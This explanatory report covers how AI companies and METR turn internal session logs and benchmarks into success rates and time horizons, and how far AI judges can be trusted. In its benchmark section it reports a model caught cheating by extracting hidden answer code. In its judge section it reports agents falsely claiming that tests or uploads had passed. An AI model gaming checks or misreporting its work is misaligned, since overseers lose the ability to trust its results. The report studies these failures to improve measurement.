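# Measuring AI capability on real work from internal task and usage records

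## Why judge AI by records of real work?

Companies that build AI systems also use them in their own work, which produces logs, code changes and messages. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures on how well their models do in that everyday work. These figures come from internal records, the data an organisation holds on the work of its staff and its AI systems. They are appealing because nobody designed the work as a test, but they are hard to check because the company that holds the records usually decides what to release. Most of what is public concerns research and engineering inside the companies.

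Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes an incident in which a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the long computations that produce a model. An engineer set Claude, Anthropic's own model, to work on the live incident with little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days of work.

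The usual unit of counting is the session, which is one continuous piece of work between a person and an AI agent (a model that can run commands and edit files by itself). An intervention is any correction, redirection or takeover by a person during a session. Anthropic mentions no correction by the engineer in this session. It would have been an intervention if the engineer had told Claude halfway through that it was looking into the wrong setting, or had taken over and finished the job by hand.

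Anthropic also sorts sessions into four difficulty tiers, based on how hard it judges the tasks to be: trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. It places the crash in the open-ended tier, where a task has no clear specification and the person asking does not know what the answer looks like. Anthropic picked this session to illustrate the tier, and the log is not public, so the example gives an idea of what a success looks like but not of how often one happens.

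### The kinds of record

Organisations keep at least five kinds of record that bear on what AI can do.

- Agent logs preserve the request, the commands that the agent ran, the errors it met and whatever the person typed back. They are the best source on how a piece of work went. But a log normally ends with the session, so a fix that fails a week later still looks like a success, and someone has to estimate separately how long a person would have needed.
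- Merged code is code that has entered the company's shared codebase. It is easy to count. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the lines it merged in May 2026 to Claude, and its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain, because lines measure quantity. Work that ends in a decision or an abandoned experiment may leave no merged code at all.
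- Tickets are entries in a tracker where staff report bugs and ask for changes. They show what somebody wanted and when somebody closed the request. They seldom show how much of the work an AI did, and small jobs often never get a ticket.
- Chat messages can supply what the other records lack, such as why a task mattered or whether colleagues trusted the result. They are also easy to quote selectively. Anthropic prints remarks from internal discussions, one of them from an employee who had written no code for about five months, and notes that they reflect individual views.
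- Staff surveys can ask directly what would have happened without AI, which no log contains. The answers are guesses. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent claimed about four times the output they would have had without any AI model, and Anthropic expects that the truth was somewhat lower. By October, informal polls in the company's chat tool were producing estimates of up to 12 times faster work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, saw those polls during a review of Anthropic and considered them very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff had answered with little effort, and a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

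### What benchmarks do well, and where they run out

Benchmarks are more controlled than these records. Every model gets the same tasks, and the examiners know in advance what counts as a right answer. SWE-bench, a standard test of programming, gives a model a real open-source codebase and a bug report, then uses the project's own tests to check whether the fix works. Anyone can run the same tasks on next year's model and compare the results directly. A company cannot simply compare models this way using its logs, because engineers may ask for different things once the tools improve.

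Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge from history to law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the realistic maximum is about 93%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and that maximum, and differences that small may be noise.

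METR found a way to put very easy and very hard tasks on one scale. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The method appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the group keeps up to date. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the work, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, t. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

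p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as task length t increases. The 50% horizon is h, since p is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon, where p is 0.8, is h/4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1.

The result describes the difficulty of tasks, and METR warns against reading it as how long an agent can work alone. Anthropic's essay makes this mistake when it reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, could work for at least 16 hours. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

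Estimating a time horizon requires tasks that the model fails, and at this pace METR began to run short of them. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. In February, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14 and a half hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could move that estimate to something like eight or 20 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

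The human times are also unreliable. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) guessed that correcting for noise in them could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but thought anything from no reduction to 60% was possible. The horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June, also depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which it detected cheating. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

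Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000. METR has nevertheless begun to use longer tasks. On 20 November 2026 it released new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, says the update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts recent models' time horizon at about one working week, doubling every 3.6 months. If these second-hand accounts are right, the 16-hour limit belongs to the older suite. The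 update also tested models on work that calls for judgement by having them design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

Test tasks are cleaner than jobs, as that last result suggests, and making them longer will not fix this on its own. METR acknowledges that most of its tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and suit a person with little context, such as a new hire. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* takes up METR's own list of differences from real work. A program does the scoring, the model has no other agents to deal with, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that it is hard to say what, if anything of substance, the benchmark shows. That goes too far, since the same tasks separate GPT-2, which managed tasks of about two seconds, from GPT-5, at around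 three hours. But METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when scoring is holistic rather than automatic. Horizons also vary by field. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software.

Forecasters who extend such curves risk extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure, which the research institute Epoch AI calls streetlighting in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success. It suggests, among other things, that companies sort their internal usage logs by a detailed list of research tasks.

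Epoch AI also tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam compares benchmarks with internal data from two AI companies. In the company data, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, though Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward. The task lengths he extrapolates from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

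Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. An expert in the field may be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate that Naam cites. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark figure is three or four times too long.

### The ladder of responsibility

Anthropic describes what the cleaner tasks leave out by looking at how a person's work changes with experience. A newcomer gets a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. Later, they get a goal without a method, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on, for instance what the team should build next quarter.

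SWE-bench sits on the bottom rung of this ladder because each task comes with a bug report and ready-made tests. METR's harder tasks leave more of the method open, but its original suite still fixed the goal and the check in advance. One task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies without losing any of its functions, which takes a person about eight hours. Internal records include many tasks that no examiner would have thought to write, and the crashing training jobs are a typical example of the middle rung.

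A good score on the top tier of open-ended tasks in Anthropic's records is evidence that Claude can investigate a problem, but little evidence that it can choose which problem to investigate. In the crash session, an engineer had already chosen the problem, and it was easy to see whether the jobs had stopped crashing. Anthropic reports that Claude is far behind skilled people at choosing goals. It will be hard to settle how well AI does this from records, because the results of a quarterly plan arrive months after the session in which someone drew it up, and nobody sees how the rejected plan would have turned out.

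### Capability, reliability, use and uplift

People cite the same records as evidence of four different things. Two of these are capability, which is what a model can do, and reliability, which is how often it does it. METR's results for GPT-5 show why the two need separate names. The model's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An engineer about to delegate a task can't tell from the horizon which group it belongs to.

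Use is the amount of work people give to a model. It depends on price, habit and trust as well as on the model's capability, so it can rise for months while the model stays the same.

Uplift is how much more a person or team produces with AI than they would without it. It is the hardest of the four to measure because nobody can observe what they would have produced without AI. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. But Anthropic lists the project among work that would not have happened otherwise, so the company gained the fixes rather than saving four years of work.

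Anthropic's figures for the spring of 2026 show how much the four can differ. METR put the 50% horizon of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. At 80% success, METR's chart puts it at four hours, according to Naam. Use had grown so much that engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024, but the research staff who answered the March poll estimated their own uplift at about four times, which Anthropic thought was too high. A manager who read the code figure as uplift would have doubled the staff's own estimate, and one who needed 80% success but planned around 16 hours would have handed over tasks four times too long.

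## How does a work log become a success rate?

A session log holds requests, commands and error messages, but no grade. To get a success rate, a company has to decide afterwards which sessions count, what the person wanted from each one, how hard that was and whether it worked. Anthropic published a series made this way in June 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed in September, and an update came out in November. Anthropic reports 76% success on its hardest tier, while OpenAI's latest figure is 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The two companies count so differently that these figures don't show whether Claude is the better researcher.

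### From session to percentage

The company starts by choosing sessions. OpenAI uses sessions from its research organisation and counts everyone who works there as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its data cover most agent use but not all, because the tools change so quickly. Anthropic uses sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and does not say which teams they came from. Neither company can include work that nobody gave to an agent. If engineers keep the hardest problems for themselves, the success rate leaves those problems out.

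Next, the analyst has to decide what counts as one task. In a single session, an engineer might ask for a repaired test, an explanation of a slow query and a short summary for colleagues. Anthropic scores whole sessions, and its rule requires the agent to succeed at the user's tasks, in the plural. An agent that gets each of three unrelated tasks right 90% of the time will get all three right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Its session success rate would therefore fall if engineers began to bundle more requests into each session, even if the agent was as good as before. OpenAI writes about tasks but sets its minimum sample in sessions, and it does not explain in its notes on method how it converts one to the other.

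A single task can also span several sessions. Suppose an agent gets stuck, and the engineer starts a new session with better instructions and gets the right answer. This is one failure and one success if the company counts sessions, but one success with some help if it counts tasks, because the engineer in effect corrected the agent by starting over. If the company looked only at the final session, which contains no correction, it would record a success with no help.

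An AI judge, a model that reads and labels session records, then gives each piece of work a difficulty tier and an outcome. OpenAI calls its judge an agentic classifier. The outcome is easy to label when the log contains the proof, as when an agent repairs a program and the tests pass. It is much harder to label when someone asks why a model scored badly on an evaluation, gets a plausible explanation and says thanks. OpenAI restricts its rates to tasks where it can find a "ground truth outcome", meaning evidence of how the work turned out. This precaution is sensible because apparently complete assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to fix, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes.

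The company puts sessions that the judge cannot label in a separate category, which it may drop, and totals the rest by model or by month. Anthropic's chart plots success rates by model, and OpenAI's plots them by month. A monthly rate combines all the models staff used that month, so it is closer to what they experienced at work. A rate by model is closer to capability, but the sessions for different models usually come from different months and therefore involve different work. Anthropic's chart has two points for Mythos Preview, one of them labelled "internal access". Comparing them might show how much the rate changes when the model stays the same, but Anthropic does not say whether both points come from an identical version.

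The success rate also depends on whether it is averaged over sessions or over people. Imagine a team of ten in which one enthusiast runs 90 sessions and succeeds in 81, while the other nine people each run ten and succeed in five. The rate over all sessions is 126 out of 180, or 70%, but the average person's rate is 54%. A chart labelled "success rate" could show either the 70%, which describes the agent's typical session, or the 54%, which describes the typical colleague's experience.

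### Openness or hours

Anthropic's four tiers rank tasks by how open-ended they are. OpenAI sorts tasks by the estimated time a person would need, in bands such as two to four hours and four to eight hours. The two scales often agree. For example, the crashing training jobs rank as hard on both, because the engineer had no clear specification to give and Anthropic estimated that the work would take a person two to three days.

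On other work, how long a task takes a person doesn't match how open-ended it is. Replacing an outdated function by hand in several hundred files could take a person all day, yet it is routine. Finding out why one evaluation score moved overnight may take a specialist 20 minutes, though at the start nobody knows what the answer will look like. An agent that is quick and thorough but poor at investigation would do well on long, repetitive tasks and badly on short, open-ended ones. This is one reason not to compare Anthropic's 76% with OpenAI's rates for long tasks. Anthropic's top tier may contain many tasks that would take a person less than an hour.

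Because hours are a unit of measurement, a company can check the estimates by paying someone to do a sample of the tasks, and can use them to fit the same kind of curve as METR's time horizons. The estimates still depend on which person the estimator has in mind. By one estimate for METR's tasks, an expert can be ten times faster than a newcomer. If so, a job that takes a newcomer six hours takes an expert 36 minutes and belongs in a different band. OpenAI describes its estimate only as being for "a human".

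Openness has no unit, but it is closer to what people want to know about an AI that might do research, which is whether it can find a method for itself. However, a task's tier depends partly on how the request is written. An engineer who writes "find out why the network is slow" has set an open-ended task. If she first spends ten minutes listing the likely causes and how to test each one, the agent gets a substantial or even a routine task. Staff who learn to write better requests will therefore move work out of the open-ended tier without making the underlying problems any easier.

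### Anthropic's series

Anthropic has a Claude judge read each session and count it as a success only if the agent clearly succeeded at the user's tasks "without requiring corrections". This rule excludes results the judge finds doubtful, and even perfect results that the agent reached after the engineer pointed out a mistake.

On the open-ended tier, the success rate under this rule reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which implies a rate of about 26% in late 2025. The chart shows each tier as a separate line, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic also says that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, even on the hardest tasks, but it gives no figure for that decline.

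The crash session passed because Claude had reproduced the crash and confirmed the fix, so the log contained the evidence the judge needed. If the engineer had suggested the right setting after an hour, the session would have counted against Claude, even though the jobs would still have recovered. If Claude had named a likely cause and nobody had tested it, the judge would have had to guess.

A rule based on corrections relies on people to notice mistakes. An engineer who accepts a wrong answer leaves much the same log as one who accepts a right answer, so only the judge can catch the difference. People also tend to check a tool less when they trust it, which could explain some of the fall in corrections at Anthropic. The published figures are not enough to tell how much.

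Anthropic did not publish how many sessions these rates are based on, how many people ran them, or what share of the work was in each tier. It also did not say how often its judge agrees with the engineers who did the work, or how it treats sessions that the judge finds unclear. The missing sample sizes matter least, because even if the figures for late 2025 and May 2026 came from only 50 sessions each, the margin of error on the 50-point rise would be about 17 points, still far too small for chance to explain the rise.

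More sessions would not help if the judge had become more lenient or easier work had moved into the top tier. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can make the rates fluctuate in the short term. Naam thinks Anthropic has not released data as detailed or as good as OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's first series

OpenAI's September report covers January to July 2026. Success rates generally rose in several time bands, though OpenAI showed the rates in charts and described only their direction in the text. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one human intervention, and agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

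In its first series, OpenAI counts a task as a success even if a person intervened, and reports interventions separately. Under Anthropic's rule, more than half of those successes in the four-to-eight-hour band would not have counted. The success rate for unaided work in that band was therefore less than half the rate OpenAI plotted over the period. If the plotted rate were 50%, for example, agents would have completed fewer than a quarter of these tasks without help.

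It is better to publish both numbers, because a research manager needs to know how much work gets done and how much staff attention it takes. The intervention figure is still crude because it records only whether a task needed at least one intervention. It counts a one-line hint the same as an hour of help, and it would not change if an agent went from needing five interventions per task to needing one.

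The same report says that OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, even when the work would take a skilled researcher several days. This is a bold claim if most successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in. Success on tasks of several days must then depend heavily on human direction, and the report gives no rate for tasks of that length.

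OpenAI also left out every task whose outcome was uncertain, and it dropped any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 different users. Leaving out the uncertain tasks can change a success rate by a surprising amount.

### What dropping the unclear sessions does

Suppose a company has 1,000 sessions in some tier. The judge labels 500 as successes and 200 as failures, and cannot decide about the other 300. The usual calculation ignores those 300:

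500 / (500 + 200) = 71%

The true success rate is between 50% (500 of 1,000), if every unclear session failed, and 80% (800 of 1,000), if every one succeeded. Any rate in that range is consistent with the logs alone. The reported 71% is correct only if the unclear sessions succeeded as often as the rest, or about 214 times out of 300.

A session log does not always show whether the task succeeded. A researcher may ask an agent to launch a training run that finishes the next day, after the session has ended. A log may also stop because the user gave up in frustration or because they got what they needed. Long and open-ended tasks probably end without a clear outcome more often than short ones, because nobody wrote a test for them in advance. If so, dropping unclear sessions distorts the results most for the tiers that people care about most. OpenAI's September report does not give the number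 of tasks it excluded as uncertain, so nobody outside the company can work out the range of possible success rates for its series.

The exclusion can also create a false trend. Suppose 650 of the 1,000 sessions succeeded and 350 failed, and the 300 unclear ones were split evenly between the two. The company would report 71%, or 500 of the 700 clear sessions. If it later switched to a judge that labeled every session correctly, it would report 65% for work of the same quality. Readers would see a six-point drop and might blame the new model.

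Counting human interventions widens the range of possible success rates further. Suppose a person stepped in during 260 of the 500 successes, slightly more than half, as in OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour band. The agent then succeeded alone in 240 sessions, and the same log now supports five different success rates.

| How the company counts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear sessions count as successes | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
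| Unclear sessions dropped | 500 / 700 | 71% |
| Unclear sessions count as failures | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |
| Only unaided successes, unclear sessions dropped | 240 / 700 | 34% |
| Only unaided successes, unclear sessions count as failures | 240 / 1,000 | 24% |

OpenAI's September method gives the 71%. Anthropic's wording gives 34% or 24%, depending on whether Anthropic drops unclear sessions. On this log, Anthropic would report less than half the rate OpenAI would. This stricter method counts in Anthropic's favour when its 76% is compared with a rate that includes assisted successes, provided that its judge is reliable and the tasks in its top tier really are hard.

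### Why 50 sessions is a low bar

OpenAI's second filter removes the wildest points from the chart but leaves a lot of noise in the others. If a point has n independent sessions and a success rate p, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side. With 50 sessions and a rate of 50%, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 36% to 64%. With the 700 judged sessions of the example above, the interval around 71% is only about three points either way.

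The difference between two months' rates is less certain than either rate alone, because both rates have sampling error. When each month has 50 sessions and a rate near 50%, the rate has to change by about 20 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. A steady rise over seven months is better evidence than a change between two neighbouring months. OpenAI describes such a rise in several bands but does not say in the text how many sessions each band contains.

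Sessions by the same person are not independent either. Someone who writes careful requests, or who works in a part of the codebase that suits the agent, will succeed repeatedly. If 50 people run ten sessions each, and the outcomes of any one person's sessions have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the success rate grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. The 500 sessions then carry about as much information as 180 independent ones. OpenAI's requirement of 50 different users guards against the extreme case, in which two or three enthusiasts produce all the sessions behind a data point.

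One drawback of the filter is that it is most likely to remove the bands with the longest tasks from the chart, since those tasks are probably the rarest and may not reach 50 sessions.

### Rates by kind of task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of 18 November 2026, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, gives actual rates. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI says agents completed these tasks "on their own" and refers to an autonomous success rate, which suggests that it now counts only unaided successes. That would bring its method closer to Anthropic's rule. Naam notes that the method changed between the two reports, so joining the November figures to the September chart would be a mistake.

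The update also breaks success down by kind of work. OpenAI highlights monitoring training runs, launching them, and writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. TechRadar adds rates for three broader categories between August and October. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives two more rates, for answering technical questions and for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

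| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

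Success rates vary widely between kinds of work. An agent that watches a training run mostly has to notice when a number goes wrong and report it. Inference code has to be correct and fast on a large system that other people depend on, and a small error can break it. But some of the gap may come from task length. If the typical monitoring task takes a person 20 minutes and the typical piece of inference code takes six hours, the table partly repeats what the time bands already show. Splitting each kind of work by time band would separate the two effects, but many cells might then have fewer than 50 sessions.

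The obvious gap in success rates from work logs is choosing what to research. In September, OpenAI classified its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which covers six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Very little of that output was high-level planning. Any success rate for planning would be based on few sessions, and it is unclear what a judge would count as success.

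An overall success rate is an average across all these kinds of work, weighted by how often people ask for each. If half of a company's tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, agents with the rates above would succeed 52% of the time. If 70% were monitoring and 30% inference code, the same agents would succeed 63% of the time. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise in its rate may come from a change in the mix of tasks, since researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved.

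### Naam's 15 minutes

In September, Ramez Naam converted OpenAI's first chart into a time horizon, with a much less flattering result. Naam counted only what agents did unaided, put the 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes, and found it flat from January to July. Naam made the argument in a guest post on Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion. Smith summarizes it in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* as showing that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process.

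OpenAI had described the same months as a period of generally rising success. Both descriptions can be true, partly because OpenAI's rising rates include tasks on which people helped. If agents get better at using hints, overall success rises while unaided success stays the same.

The other reason has to do with the shape of the curve. An 80% horizon depends on how reliable agents are on short tasks, and it can stand still while they improve a great deal on long ones. The rates in OpenAI's November update show how this works. METR's curve can also be written as

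ln(p / (1 − p)) = −β ln(t / h)

with the same symbols as before: h is the 50% horizon and β the steepness. Two time bands give two equations, which is enough to solve for h and β. Take the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, which is about 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter band and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer one. The results for March and October are as follows.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
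|---|---|---|
| Success at 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Steepness β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The success rate doubled on the shorter band and nearly tripled on the longer one. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the four months Anthropic gives for METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon grew by only three minutes because the curve rose at the long end and became flatter.

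This calculation is rough, because both bands lie far from 15 minutes and two points always fit a two-parameter curve perfectly. If October's 46% had been 44%, the 80% horizon would be 9 minutes, and if it had been 48%, the horizon would be 26 minutes. Across that range, the 50% horizon would stay between about 1 hour 50 minutes and 2 hours 35 minutes. Success rates for shorter tasks could make the 80% horizon much more precise, but it would still be more sensitive than the 50% horizon to small errors in the data.

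Impossible tasks, where the request is too vague to satisfy or the tools the agent needs are broken, make this worse. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, and on the rest the agent has a 50% horizon of one hour, with β = 1. Its 80% horizon on the possible tasks is 15 minutes. To reach 80% over all tasks, it has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones (0.80 / 0.85), which it does only for tasks of up to about 4 minutes. The measured 50% horizon shrinks much less, from 60 minutes to 42. If more than 20% of tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length.

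Naam's 16-minute figure, from the November version of the argument, already accounts for this problem by allowing for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools. Naam reports that the uncertainty in this adjustment does not much change the conclusions. Google DeepMind has published a similar chart, but it covers only one period, so the nine minutes Naam reads from it cannot show a trend. The longer OpenAI series no longer supports the word "flat". Naam now says the 80% horizon grew from June to October, though far more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks had predicted.

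An 80% success standard suits work that nobody will check, such as having an agent restart failed jobs overnight. The relevant horizon for such work is discouragingly short, at about 15 minutes. A researcher who reads every result before using it can accept a lower success rate. If she hands over eight tasks of two to four hours each, she can expect three or four to be completed. Whether this saves her any time depends on how quickly she can identify the failures.

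## How far can the labels for success and difficulty be trusted?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's success rates depend on whether an AI judge can tell from a session record whether the work went well. The judge may not read the full record. METR (2026) tried such a judge on 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January. One model summarized the long logs, keeping the code changes intact, and a second model judged the sessions from those summaries. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions that developers had made public, and cut each long agent message to 500 characters in the longest sessions.

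### What the judge misses

A session log ends too early to show faults that surface weeks later. Anthropic acknowledges this gap in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study in which a model labelled about 400,000 user sessions in Claude Code. Anthropic cannot see whether anyone later used the code or threw it away.

Users who give up often leave no complaint in the log, and METR's judge tended to mark those sessions as successful. It also read each log in isolation, so it missed cases where the user started again in a new session or undid the work later. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much unrecorded failures could lower the average success score. An AI judge gave the nearly 18,000 sessions it collected from open-source developers an average of 73 out of 100. If abandoned sessions missing from the data made up 10% of all sessions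 and scored zero, the average would be 66. At 30%, it would be 51.

Other users accept poor work. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, developers kept 65% of the lines it produced, compared with 56% in sessions where they and the agent both wrote code. An automatic scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line in this agent-written code as in code people wrote themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher acceptance rate may reflect less scrutiny rather than better code.

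Agents also sometimes claim success when they have failed. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent did. In 23% of them, the agent had misreported its work, for example by claiming that tests or uploads had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that they hadn't. Objections became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. These figures include only the false reports that developers caught. If nobody replies to the agent's closing summary, a false claim in it may be the judge's main evidence.

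An agent can also complete a task but do damage along the way, which a success rate doesn't measure. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts labelled web-agent runs for side effects separately from success. One such side effect was an agent buying several irrelevant products when the user had asked for a single product.

### Signals of success, from weak to strong

A company can ask for stronger evidence than the absence of a complaint.

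| Signal | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nobody objected during the session | The user may not have checked, or may have given up |
| Passing tests | The code does what the tests check | The tests may miss the real problem |
| Merged code | A reviewer accepted the change | Reviewers overlook faults and disagree with each other |
| Code still in place months later | Nobody has had enough reason to remove it | Perhaps nobody uses it |

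The choice of signal can greatly change the measured success rate. Anthropic applied two rules to the same sessions in its study of Claude Code users. Among users with at least intermediate expertise in their task, a judge that read the transcript found at least partial success in 91–92% of sessions. Only 28–33% met the stricter rule, which required full success and hard evidence such as a passing test, a matching commit (a saved change to the code) or the user's explicit confirmation.

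The stricter rule mislabels some sessions too, because a good explanation of an old codebase may leave no hard evidence of success. It also favors talkative users. In sessions that produced code, managers had a slightly higher success rate under this rule than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests that managers may be more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

Passing automatic tests is weaker evidence of success than it seems. In March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written code changes. The changes came from five models and addressed 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the SWE-bench programming benchmark. The maintainers knew that the changes had passed the tests but not whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects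 had merged years earlier, and accepted 68% of them.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem.

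The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the change after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since. But a company that counts passing tests as success would make the same kind of error with its own records.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests for their own solution, so a different but valid one may fail. METR found little of this in its sample. The maintainers reviewed some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one of those issues.

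Merging is a better signal, but it is still noisy. When the maintainers reviewed human-written fixes that their own projects had once merged, they rejected about a third of them. Whether the code is still there months later would be the strongest of the four signals, but it is the hardest to get. Baumann and colleagues found that 59% of agent-produced code survived into a commit, but they did not track it after that. By the time the company had measured a six-month survival rate, it would probably be using a newer model.

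### How judge errors change a success rate

Two numbers describe how often a judge is right. Sensitivity is the share of truly successful sessions that the judge labels as successes, and specificity is the share of truly failed sessions that it labels as failures. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the resulting error as

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

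The true rate is the share of sessions that succeeded, and the observed rate is the share that the judge labels as successes. The first product is the share of sessions that the judge correctly labels as successes, and the second is the share that failed but that it labels as successes.

Suppose half of all sessions succeed, and the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9. The observed rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50%, which is correct because the two kinds of error cancel. If specificity then falls to 0.7, the observed rate rises to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%, even though the agents are no better. Specificity could fall this way if the company switched to a more lenient judge, or if newer agents wrote more convincing summaries of failed work.

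A judge whose errors stay the same has the opposite effect and makes progress look smaller than it is. The observed change is the true change multiplied by

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

which statisticians call Youden's J. With both numbers at 0.9, J is 0.8, and a true rise of 50 points appears as a rise of 40. If Anthropic's judge were this good throughout, the rise from 26% to 76% on open-ended tasks would correspond to a true rise from 20% to about 83%.

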